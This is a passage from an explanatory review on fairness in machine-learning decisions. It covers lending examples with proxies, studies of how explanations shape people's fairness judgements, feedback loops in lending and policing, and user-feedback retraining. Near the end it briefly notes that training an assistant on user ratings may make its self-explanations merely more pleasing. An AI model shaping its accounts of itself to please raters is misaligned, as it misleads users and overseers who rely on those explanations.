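| Would repay, but refused | 12 (20%) | 8 (20%) |
| Would default, but approved | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 56 | 44 |

The error rates are equal, but group B's approval rate is only 79% of group A's, which just fails the 80% rule. The lender can't fix this without making the error rates unequal. When groups repay at different rates, both standards can hold only if the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make its model useless.

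The difficulty with treating like cases alike is that somebody has to decide which differences between applicants matter. The lender from the earlier examples scores only income and account age, so two people with the same figures get the same score whatever their ethnicity. That is equal treatment if account age is a fair thing to consider, but this is much less clear if account age mostly reflects how recently someone immigrated.

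### What the literature claims

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles, most published between 2016 and 2022, and sorted their claims into seven types. The table counts the articles on each side, and some appear on both.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | In support | Raising doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving fairness, of no specified kind | 17 | 2 |
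| Reporting on measurable fairness | 61 | 10 |
| Finding the sources of unfairness | 43 | 2 |
| Reducing measurable unfairness | 39 | 2 |
| Informing people's judgements of fairness | 48 | 39 |
| Improving people's perceptions of fairness | 22 | 7 |
| Letting people apply their own ideas of fairness | 21 | 2 |

The claim about people's judgements is by far the most disputed. The other claims may have been doubted less partly because fewer researchers have tested them with users. Only 29 of the 175 articles report studies with human participants. Deck and colleagues argue that much of the optimism is misplaced. Many articles don't specify what kind of fairness they mean or why using a sensitive feature would be wrong, and some expect explanation methods to do things they can't.

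Mumuni and Mumuni were still optimistic after the survey, writing in 2025 that explanation methods can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions regardless of gender, race or religion. This combines four claims that each need separate evidence: that explanations help auditors find bias, that they help users judge fairness, that they make the joint decisions of people and models fairer, and that they give affected people a fair process.

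### Why a zero for ethnicity proves little

Auditors have the best chance of using explanations to find bias, because they have time, training and access to many cases. Baker and Xiang describe researchers who used LIME to examine models that predicted juvenile reoffending. The researchers found that the models relied largely on static variables where these were available, and took this as a sign that the models were learning to be biased.

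The obvious check is whether a model gives any weight to a protected feature. The lender's model adds 0.6 times income to 0.4 times account age and approves applicants who score at least 5. Suppose half the applicants belong to an ethnic majority and have an account age of 6, while the other half belong to a minority of mostly recent immigrants and have an account age of 3. Incomes of 4, 5, 6 and 7 are equally common in both groups.

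| Income | Majority applicant | Minority applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8, refused | 3.6, refused |
| 5 | 5.4, approved | 4.2, refused |
| 6 | 6.0, approved | 4.8, refused |
| 7 | 6.6, approved | 5.4, approved |
| Approval rate | 75% | 25% |

The model has no input for ethnicity, so ethnicity contributes zero to every score. Yet the lender approves majority applicants three times as often as minority applicants, because account age acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Compared with the average, account age adds 0.6 to each majority applicant's score and subtracts 0.6 from each minority applicant's.

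An auditor who sees only these explanations can't tell that anything is wrong. To compare approval rates across ethnic groups, the auditor first needs each applicant's ethnicity, which lenders often don't have. Goyal and colleagues had to invent a gender for every borrower in their loan data because US lenders aren't allowed to consider gender and the records didn't include it.

Explanations become more useful once the auditor knows there is a gap. The average scores differ by 1.2 points, and SHAP attributes all of this to account age, since incomes are the same in both groups. But to find out whether the gap is justified, the auditor needs repayment records to check whether account age predicts repayment equally well in both groups. A short account history may be a warning sign in someone who has lived in the country for decades but mean nothing in someone who arrived three years ago.

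These records will be incomplete, because the lender learns only whether the people it approved repay. In this example, every minority borrower it approved has an income of 7. The auditor would need more evidence, perhaps from other lenders or from a trial in which the lender approves some applicants it would normally refuse.

Suppose the evidence shows that immigrants with short histories repay as reliably as majority applicants with the same income. The lender could correct its model by adding 1.2 points to every minority applicant's score, which would bring both approval rates to 75%. Ethnicity would then contribute plus or minus 0.6 for every applicant. A check for protected features would pass the old model and fail the better one. Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance for a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. But if short histories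 predicted default equally well in both groups, the extra points would go to people less likely to repay, and the lender would have to choose between definitions of fairness, which explanations cannot settle.

Deleting a protected feature can even create the problem. Suppose an earlier version of the model started everyone at 1.2 points, gave account age a weight of 0.2 and subtracted 0.6 for minority applicants. If the developers delete ethnicity and retrain the model to match its past decisions, the weight on account age can rise to 0.4. Every score in the table stays the same, but the discrimination no longer appears in the explanation. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) call this shift of influence to associated features "induced discrimination" and found that leading methods for training fair models can cause it.

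The zero also depends on a technical setting. The simple SHAP formula for linear models assumes that features are independent, but here ethnicity predicts account age. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines SHAP to allow for such connections by estimating unknown features from the known ones. If an analyst adds ethnicity to the list of features, learning first that an applicant belongs to the minority lowers the expected score by 0.6, and then learning the account age changes nothing. In the reverse order, account age accounts for the whole 0.6. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature −0.3, so ethnicity can get either 0 or −0.3 for the same applicant and model. The −0.3 is a better warning, though a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the model uses ethnicity directly.

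Developers can also produce explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. Pi adds that explanation methods often check whether a model uses features tied to protected attributes, even though the bias may already be in the data. An auditor should therefore start with decisions and outcomes for each group and use explanations to investigate any gaps.

### How people judge fairness from explanations

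Most users don't have an auditor's data and have to judge fairness from the cases they see. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help users do this. They trained a model on Florida criminal records, with race as a feature, to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and a second version on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%.

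Each of 160 crowd workers saw six predictions from one version, with one of four styles of explanation. Two styles described the model as a whole, showing either how much each feature counted or how often past defendants in each category had reoffended. The other two concerned the individual defendant, giving either the outcomes of matching past cases or a counterfactual explanation. In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race was enough to reverse the prediction.

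Participants rated predictions from the adjusted model as fairer. They also rated the two cases that depended on race as less fair than the other four, and explanations of individual cases showed this difference more clearly than descriptions of the whole model. Counterfactuals seemed to work best, which is unsurprising since they stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But the evidence for differences between explanation styles is fairly weak, because only 20 people saw each combination of model and explanation and the overall effect of style was marginal.

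About a third of the participants considered it fair, or were neutral about it, to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one. An explanation can show people what a model does, but they judge it by their own standards. Real users would also much less often see cases where changing the defendant's race reverses the prediction, which reveal the bias. These were a third of the cases Dodge and colleagues showed participants, but only 23 of the 1,056 in the test data (about 2%).

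The counterfactuals worked because race was an input to the model. The lender's model does not use ethnicity as an input, so a counterfactual that changed only an applicant's ethnicity would never reverse a decision, and participants who saw it might well be reassured.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) shows how much judgements of fairness can differ from a model's actual results. In the study, 600 people decided whether each of 14 short online biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations from a model. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

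The highlighted words came from two real models, one for each vocabulary. The researchers had picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so both made the same mistakes, all of which followed stereotypes. Both models labelled three of the four women professors as teachers and three of the four men teachers as professors, but got every man professor and woman teacher right.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fairness of the model with job-related words at 3.53 and the model with gendered words at 2.54, although both models had treated the same people in exactly the same way. Participants had reason to rate the second model lower, since a model that sorts people by pronouns would probably do worse on other biographies, and many people object to using gender whatever the result. But anyone who took the higher rating as evidence of equal error rates would have been badly wrong.

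### Whether joint decisions become fairer

In Schoeffer's experiment, explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The recommendations were right for eight of the 14 biographies, or 57%. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations showing job-related words and 58.0% with explanations showing gendered words. These differences could easily be due to chance.

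The explanations changed whom the mistakes affected. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. This was already much smaller than the model's 75-point gap, because participants overrode many of its recommendations. Explanations that showed gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while those that showed job-related words made it wider than it was without explanations. The gender gap among teachers mislabelled as professors changed in the same directions.

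Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that people whose explanations showed gendered words overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than people whose explanations showed job-related words. They reclassified more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct. Across both groups, people who considered the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who considered it fairest overrode 31%. The extra overrides included correct and incorrect recommendations in about the same proportion as before.

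The gendered words made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But they did so by shifting mistakes from women to men, and accuracy fell little only because of how the researchers had chosen the biographies. Of the six women the model labelled as teachers, three were teachers and three were professors, so a person who overrode all six recommendations would have corrected three mistakes and made three new ones. If the model had been right about five of the six, overriding them all would have corrected one mistake and made five new ones.

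Goyal and colleagues studied proxies, which are closer to the lender's problem. They had 350 people predict whether borrowers on Prosper, a US lending website, would repay on time. The researchers had trained the model on data in which women were more likely to pay late. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others instead saw the borrower's university, which could be a women's college. In both cases the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

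Participants judged ten borrowers, with or without a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The researchers then told everyone that the model favoured men by more than the 80% rule allows. Some participants had seen the borrowers' universities, and the researchers also told some of this group which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers. The table shows the effects on whether people noticed unfairness and on women's approval rate relative to men's.

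| | Noticing unfairness | Women's approvals relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Gender shown: adding explanations | more | lower |
| University shown: adding explanations | no clear change | lower |
| University shown: revealing the bias and the link to gender, without explanations | more | no clear change |
| University shown: revealing both, with explanations | more | higher |
| Explanations and warnings together, compared with neither | more | no clear change |

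Explanations alone made decisions less fair, even when participants could see gender in the chart and recognised that the model was unfair. When the chart showed universities, they didn't recognise the unfairness. People without explanations relied on their own ideas about colleges, and one mentioned never having heard of Kenyon College. People with explanations picked up the model's prejudice, much as the estate agent learns from a model to overvalue balconies. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

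Explanations also raised accuracy, but this gain could be misleading. The researchers had built the link between gender and late payment into the data, so people could score higher by agreeing with the biased model. A lender whose records contain past discrimination could have the same problem.

Warnings helped most when people also had explanations, presumably because the chart let them see how much the university had counted against a particular applicant. Practice seems unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement, because people without explanations had the same practice and their decisions became no fairer. It could still have contributed, since everyone received a warning before the second set of borrowers. However, decisions made with explanations and full warnings were about as unfair as those made with neither (last row of the table), so the warnings may mostly have offset unfairness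 that the explanations had introduced.

Seeing gender in an explanation led to more resistance in Schoeffer's experiment but more agreement in Goyal's, most likely because of the other information shown with it. Schoeffer's participants saw only gendered words, which made the recommendation look baseless. Goyal's chart showed gender as one of six features, and the other five gave participants respectable reasons to reach the same conclusion. One participant supported a prediction against a woman by pointing to the "large amount of negatives aside from gender". Real models nearly always mix good reasons with bad ones, so Goyal's result is probably the better guide to practice.

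Wang, Liang and Yin found a similar result in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, which studied people bidding in rental housing markets with help from biased models. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, explanations made people's decisions less fair, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions. This lasting effect is plausible given Bauer's finding that people carry beliefs from explanations into later decisions. It matters more when a model learns from its users, because those later decisions may become its training data.

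### A fair process for the person refused

An explanation might still be worth giving to a refused applicant as a matter of respect, even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Deck and colleagues report some evidence that explanations make people feel better informed, but the evidence on whether they make the process or its outcome seem fairer is mostly inconclusive. In one experiment they cite, the outcome mattered most, and people tended to consider an unfavourable decision unfair whatever explanation came with it.

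This is partly reasonable, because an applicant should think less of a lender's process if an explanation reveals that it counted something irrelevant. Deck and colleagues therefore argue that the aim should be appropriate perceptions of fairness, meaning that people see a system as fair only when it is. A company that tries to raise its fairness ratings has a different aim. One study in their survey found that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair decision, because it attracts the fewest complaints.

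The refused applicant also has less information than anyone else. A minority applicant with an income of 6 learns that account age lowered the score by 0.6. The explanation doesn't show that a majority applicant with the same income was approved, or that the lender approves only a quarter of minority applicants. The applicant could use the explanation to correct a wrong account age, but would need figures for both groups to complain about discrimination. A lender could publish those figures, and a regulator or consumer organisation could collect them.

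Deck and colleagues also draw on an older account of fair procedures from research on organisations, which requires decisions to be consistent, accurate, ethical, representative of those affected, free from bias and open to correction. Explanations may help reveal bias or inaccuracy, but correction requires an appeal to somebody with the power to change the decision. Pi notes that many researchers regard an explanation as a precondition for such an appeal, while critics object that appeals burden the person who has already been treated badly.

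### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations from methods like LIME tend to be less faithful for minorities, whose cases are often sparse or unusual in the data. Suppose an explainer's simple model agrees with the lender's model on 95% of 900 majority applicants and 80% of 100 minority applicants. Overall agreement is 93.5%, but minority applicants are four times as likely to receive an explanation that doesn't match their decision. This makes them more likely to contest the wrong thing or follow useless advice. Developers could detect this gap by measuring faithfulness separately for each group, and they would have to repeat the measurement after every model update.

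A faithful explanation can also reveal unequal reasoning behind equal decisions. Suppose the lender weights income at 0.6 and account age at 0.4 for men, but swaps the weights for women. A man and a woman with 6 for both features each score 6 and get their loans, but their explanations differ because income contributed more to his score and account age more to hers. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias and argue that tests of outcomes can miss it, which can happen when approval rates match. But a rule like this will eventually harm someone. With an income of 7 and an account age of 3, a man would score 5.4 and get the loan, while a woman would score 4.6 and be refused.

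Their proposed definition of a fair explanation is

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation a person receives, A is the protected attribute, and X_rel contains the features relevant to the task, excluding A and its proxies. Among people with the same relevant features, the explanations must follow the same distribution in each group.

Under this definition, the swapped weights are unfair, but whether the proxy example is unfair depends on whether account age counts as relevant, which the definition does not settle. If account age is relevant, people with the same income and account age get identical explanations, so the lender passes. If it is a proxy, the comparison is between people with the same income, and the lender fails because account age contributes +0.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority.

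Popoola and Sheppard derive five requirements from this principle:

1. Similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
2. Changing only a person's protected attribute leaves the explanation roughly the same.
3. The overall distribution of explanations doesn't differ systematically between groups.
4. Acting on an explanation costs people in each group about the same.
5. People in every group can equally well understand, contest and act on their explanations.

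The lender's original model meets the second requirement because ethnicity isn't an input. It fails the fourth because a minority applicant needs an income of 6.33 for approval, while a majority applicant needs 4.33. Popoola and Sheppard rate simple scorecards as able to satisfy the first four requirements by design. The lender's model is about as simple as a scorecard can be and still fails one of them, so simplicity doesn't prevent such failures, though it makes them easy to find.

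Developers can also build the principle into training. One method that Popoola and Sheppard describe adds a penalty for explanations that differ between groups. For a linear model it comes to

penalty = Σ_j (w_j × (b_j1 − b_j0))²

where w_j is the weight on feature j, and b_j1 and b_j0 are the two groups' average values for that feature among people with the same outcome. If borrowers who repay have the same average income in both groups but account ages of 6 and 3, the lender's penalty is (0.6 × 0)² + (0.4 × 3)² = 1.44. Halving the weight on account age would reduce it to 0.36. This puts pressure on exactly the proxy that a zero for ethnicity conceals. But it does so whether or not account age is a good predictor of repayment, so developers would still need the auditor's repayment records to decide how strong the penalty should be.

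Popoola and Sheppard also argue that an explainer with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that the model's reasoning is fair, because a fair model and an unfair one can produce the same explanations. Such explainers can still find faults.

No existing metric covers the fifth requirement. A recent immigrant and a long-standing customer could receive the same faithful explanation about account age, and only the customer might know what it means or whom to call about it. To find such differences, developers would have to test explanations with people from each group.

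## Fairness when users' feedback retrains the model

A model can pass a fairness test at release and become unfair later, even if nobody involved is prejudiced, because people's use of the model determines what data it trains on next. For example, a lender sees repayments only from people it approved, police find crime mostly where they look for it, and people who get poor service leave and stop contributing data.

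### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

Suppose a lender's model approves every type of applicant whose recorded repayment rate is at least 80%. Applicants with long and short account histories both have a true repayment rate of 85%, and the lender begins by approving everyone. In the first year it lends to 200 people with long histories and 20 with short ones, and most of the 20 are recent immigrants. Five of the 20 default through bad luck (the chance of at least five defaults is about 17%). The recorded repayment rate for short histories is now 75%, so the updated model refuses everyone with a short history. The chance of the same mistake about the 200 people with long histories is only about 2%, because luck affects the repayment rate of a larger group less.

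The lender won't discover its mistake, because it no longer lends to anyone with a short history. If it had been too optimistic about these applicants, it would have kept lending to them and seen the defaults. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that employers likewise see how people perform only if they hire them, and courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them.

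An explanation would correctly show a refused applicant that a short account history counted against them. It wouldn't show that this judgement rests on 20 borrowers, or that the lender has stopped collecting evidence. Monitoring would show approvals for short histories falling from 100% to zero, but not whether the fall was justified.

To find that out, the lender has to approve some people its model would refuse. If it lent to 20 more applicants with short histories, chosen at random, about 17 would repay. The record would then be 32 out of 40, or 80%, just enough for approval. The choice has to be random because a loan officer who picked the 20 most promising applicants would learn little about the rest. But if the low estimate had been right, the lender would have made 20 loans below its usual standard, some of them to people who couldn't afford the repayments.

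### Patrols that follow old records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Ensign and colleagues model it as an urn containing red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

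If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn should end up half red and half black. But if it starts with one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely, because finding crime in a neighbourhood early on sends more patrols there later. A small difference in crime rates makes the imbalance worse. If each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the system eventually sends every patrol to B.

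A simplified version shows why. Suppose the police divide each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's discoveries, starting with an even split. In the first year they discover 1.1 times as many crimes in B as in A, which is the true ratio. In the second year B gets 1.1 times as many patrols and still has 1.1 times the crime rate, so they discover 1.21 times as many crimes there. By year 10, B gets 2.4 times as many patrols as A, and by year 25 almost ten times as many. The urn changes more slowly because it keeps all its old records, but it moves in the same direction.

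Reports from residents weaken the loop, since they arrive wherever the officers are. Ensign and colleagues derive A's long-run share of patrols as

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

where λ is A's true share of crime. If reports and discoveries count equally, κ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by their difference. For rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 21 and A gets 46.4% of patrols, close to its 47.6% share of crime. For rates of 10% and 20%, κ is 3 and A gets 26.8% instead of 33.3%.

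The historical records that start the loop can differ greatly from the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on data about Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac. One district had 609 past incidents and another, picked at random, had seven. Estimated drug use was much more even, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first district had 99% of the two districts' records but 61% of their estimated drug use. When only discovered crimes counted, the model eventually sent every patrol there.

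A faithful explanation of such a system would be that it chose the district because many incidents had been recorded there. A police chief would probably find that sensible, and might not ask how many were recorded only because officers were there to see them. Counting discoveries per visit would help, because in the earlier example the rates are 10% and 11% however unevenly the police divide their patrols. This requires some visits to both neighbourhoods, which a few random patrols would guarantee.

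Ensign and colleagues propose a filter that discards a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose the police send 90 patrols to A and 10 to B, and the crime rate is 10% in both. On average, they discover nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 from each. With this filter, the urn and a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, both settled near the correct rates, though the PredPol simulation was less steady. But the filter relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search people more readily in one neighbourhood, discoveries per visit are biased too, and random patrols won't fix that.

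### Users who leave

People who get poor results from a product may stop using it, and then they stop supplying data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group of users as

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

Here λ_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, R_k is the group's average loss (such as its error rate), ν is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

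Suppose a speech recogniser gains 100 users a month from each of two accent groups, and the share of users who leave each month equals their group's error rate. If the error rate is 20% for both, each group stays at 500 users, because it also loses 100 a month. Then an update lowers the error rate to 10% for the first group and raises it to 30% for the second. The first group grows towards 1,000 users and the second shrinks towards 333. The average error across all users falls from 20% to 15%, so a developer who watches only the average sees an improvement. In the next round of training, the first group has three times the weight of the second.

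A classifier that starts out fair can become unfair as it is retrained. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size for whom a classifier was initially about equally accurate. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, and retraining then favoured that group. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the least favourable mix of users within a set distance of the observed one. In practice, it minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)², so losses below a threshold η count as zero and any excess above it is squared. With η at 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16. Training therefore gives more weight to the people the model serves worst, and the developers don't need to know which group anyone belongs to.

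To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from crowd workers who copied out tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete system. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The researchers used these answers to simulate users leaving over time and did not observe real departures. They also consider the method unsuitable for loans, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

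Explanations are especially weak here because the people who most need them have stopped using the system. The recogniser could faithfully show a current user which sounds led it to a wrong word, but neither that explanation nor a survey of current users would reach those who gave up. A developer could instead recruit a fixed panel of speakers at random from the public, including former users, and test every version on them. In the example, these tests would show the second group's error rate rising from 20% to 30%, regardless of who was still a customer.

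### Lay users adjusting a loan model

Ideally, users see an explanation, notice unfair treatment and correct it. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, built a loan system to let users do this, based on the principles of explanatory debugging. It used a logistic regression model trained on a financial company's decisions about 1,000 applications. The model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, which fails the 80% rule. The ratio in the company's own decisions was 0.854, so training had made the disparity worse.

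The researchers gave 388 people 20 minutes with the system. Participants could see the weight on every feature, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag the weights up or down. Pooling the suggestions of the 230 people who changed weights raised the approval ratio from 0.718 to 0.814. When the researchers applied each person's suggestions separately, those of 115 people raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and those of the other 115 lowered it, to 0.63.

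The two halves gave different weight to features such as credit risk and type of loan, but didn't differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. This suggests that much of the disparity came through proxies for nationality.

The pooled result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers averaged the weights suggested for each application and used them only for that application, keeping the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. This shows that people can improve the decisions they review, but a lender needs one set of weights that also works for new applicants. The participants also never saw what their changes did.

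Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, addressed both problems by retraining a more complex model on public loan data and testing it on separate applications. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed the outcome and added the case to the training data. In one experiment, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. In another, 66 people each had their own copy of the model, which retrained after every piece of feedback. They saw new fairness figures each time and could undo their latest change. The table shows the results of pooling the feedback. Each ratio is the approval rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured.

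| | Effects hidden: before | After unfair marks | Effects shown: before | After unfair marks | After marks and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

People who couldn't see the effects of their feedback improved all three ratios slightly, while those who could see them made the pooled model worse for age and gender. Adding the second group's weight changes made it worse still. Seeing the effects didn't bring the expected benefit, but the experiments used different training data, so they don't prove that it did harm.

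One likely reason is that participants saw the effects on their own copies, not on the pooled model. Everyone also got the applications in the same order, so many participants reviewed the same ones and may have given them contradictory labels in the pooled data. In the personal copies, the results for age depended on the measure. The approval ratio fell by 6% to 7% on average, while the gap in error rates between age groups narrowed by 5% to 7%.

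Participants also disagreed about what fairness meant for loans. Of the 66, 31 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose not disadvantaging protected groups disproportionately, and nine chose treating similar people alike. Someone who chose the first definition might see nothing wrong with a falling approval ratio. In the experiment with hidden effects, more participants adjusted the weight of car ownership than that of any other feature. Thirty-nine did so, cutting it by 63% on average, which would not count as an improvement on any standard fairness measure.

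Taka and colleagues conclude that marking unfair decisions and adjusting weights is a good way to capture lay people's views. Their results support this more strongly than they support retraining a lender's model directly on the feedback. Twenty minutes was too short for many participants, and the researchers recommend at least an hour.

### Turning bias corrections into training data

FairCaipi, a method from 2023, adapts CAIPI's counterexamples to fairness. It treats an explanation as biased if belonging to the disadvantaged group counts towards refusal, or belonging to the favoured group counts towards approval. For example, if SHAP shows that being a woman contributed to an applicant's rating as a bad risk, FairCaipi adds a copy of her record with the gender changed to male and the rating unchanged.

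Its developers tested it on 1,000 German credit records with a simulated user and 100 rounds of feedback. The simulated user corrected a biased explanation in about 30 rounds and a wrong label in about 35, and the rest needed no correction. The gap in approval rates between men and women fell from 8.9 percentage points to 4.5, and a combined gap in error rates fell from 15.7 points to 9.1. A standard alternative, which reweights the training data to equalise approvals, closed the approval gap completely but widened the error gap to 18.2 points.

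These are useful gains, though the corrected labels may account for some of them. But the gap in false positives began to grow again after about 80 rounds of feedback. The method works only on a protected feature that the model uses, so it would miss a proxy such as account age. Satriani and colleagues report that, on photographs, correcting explanations also helped balance error rates between male and female predictions.

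The simulated user recognised every biased explanation by a fixed rule. Real users may miss or approve of some biased explanations, so FairCaipi can show users fairness figures before and after each update and warn them when a correction, or a failure to correct, makes the figures worse.

### Whose feedback counts

Pooling feedback favours the group that gives the most of it. Suppose 90 users from a majority group want account age to have a weight of 0.4, and 10 users from a minority group want 0.1. The average is 0.37, so the minority has little influence. Averaging within each group first and then between the groups gives 0.25, but the lender would have to know who belongs to which group and decide that the groups deserve equal say.

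The people who give feedback may not be those the model affects. Someone whose loan the bank refused, for example, has no account to log in to and probably can't give feedback. Nakao and colleagues recruited crowd workers, about two thirds of them men and nearly 90% from Europe, and grouped them by cultural traits attributed to their countries, such as discomfort with uncertainty. Every group's pooled suggestions raised the approval ratio, but the results ranged from 0.792 to 0.888, so whether the model passed the 0.8 test could depend on which group gave feedback.

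An "unfair" mark is also ambiguous. A user may mark the approval of an immigrant's loan as unfair out of prejudice, and reversing that decision would teach the model to refuse similar people. Some participants in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues didn't object to using race to predict crime, so prejudiced feedback is realistic.

Marking decisions as unfair can lead to more refusals, even when users mean well. In the experiment by Nakao and colleagues, 57.6% of the "unfair" marks were on approvals of citizens and 7.9% were on approvals of foreigners. If the researchers had reversed every marked decision, as Taka and colleagues did, about two thirds of the reversals would have turned approvals into refusals. Turning approvals into refusals can raise the approval ratio without helping anyone. A lender that approves 75% of the majority and 25% of the minority could pass the 80% rule by cutting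 the majority's approval rate to 31%.

Taka and colleagues suggest identifying people who consistently give bad feedback and excluding their contributions. They acknowledge that what counts as bad depends on the fairness measure, so a lender that filters feedback this way overrules some of its users' ideas of fairness. That may be right, particularly where the law forbids discrimination, but the lender should disclose it rather than present the result as what its users wanted.

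Developers can also look for prejudice in the data after training. Pradhan (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, describes Gopher, a system that searches for coherent subsets of the training data whose removal or alteration would most reduce a model's bias. In an adaptive model, developers might use such a search to trace bias to one branch's feedback or one month's labels, which they couldn't do with feature attribution.

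Another approach is to teach people to judge more fairly before the model learns from their feedback. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes software that fits a simple model to someone's past judgements and trains a fairer version of it. The software then picks the examples most likely to move the person's judgements towards those of the fairer version, and suggests a different judgement for each. This could improve the feedback, but whoever defines the fairer version has considerable power over what users learn to consider fair.

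A lender could let users influence its model without letting them decide which version it releases. It would train a candidate model on their feedback, compare its approval and error rates for each group with the current model's, and release the candidate only if it met limits set in advance. If the candidate failed, the feedback would still be useful because it shows where users think the current model is wrong.

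### Monitoring fairness as borrowers change

Fairness can also deteriorate through drift, without any feedback from users. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) studied this with data for 2015 to 2024, built to imitate changing economic conditions. Each year, the models were retrained on all earlier years, then scored the next year's borrowers. The gap in positive predictions between racial groups varied from about 1 to 3 percentage points. It was most unstable during a recession in 2020 and 2021, when unemployment rose from about 5% to over 15%.

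John also updated the explanations. The best method compared each applicant with recent borrowers instead of a fixed historical sample, which made SHAP's ranking of the features more stable from year to year. Adjusting the decision thresholds for each group reduced the average gap between groups by 2.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 3.5) without loss of predictive performance, but a lender could do that without explanations.

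The models were also too weak for their fairness figures to mean much. Their F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was generally below 0.07. With default rates of 15% to 23%, this implies that they caught fewer than about one defaulter in 20 at the threshold John used. They must have classed nearly everyone as a good risk, so any gap between groups would be small. A lender with a stricter threshold could see much larger gaps from the same scores.

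A lender monitoring real borrowers also has to allow for chance. If it approves about 80% of applicants and compares two groups of 500, the gap between their approval rates will vary by about 5 percentage points in either direction through luck. With groups of 50 and 950, it will vary by about 11 points. A group that has shrunk because the model served it badly is therefore the hardest to monitor, and the lender may have to combine several months of the group's data or recruit a separate sample to tell whether an update has done harm.

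## Assistants that learn from user ratings and explain themselves in words

Users of a chat assistant like ChatGPT can rate its answers and ask it to explain them. The same model produces both the answers and the explanations, so training that makes the answers more pleasing may also make the explanations more pleasing.

### Ratings, memories and new versions

An assistant's answer depends on the model's parameters, θ, and on the text the model receives. In many products, that text includes stored information about the user, m, as well as the question, q:

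answer = f_θ(q, m)

Ratings can change θ only if developers use them in a later round of training. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain that current language models stay largely the same after release because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. Memories change m but not θ. If a user mentions being vegetarian and later asks for dinner ideas, the assistant can leave out meat without retraining.

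Developers often collect ratings as comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then typically train a separate reward model to predict these choices. If it gives the answers scores of r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

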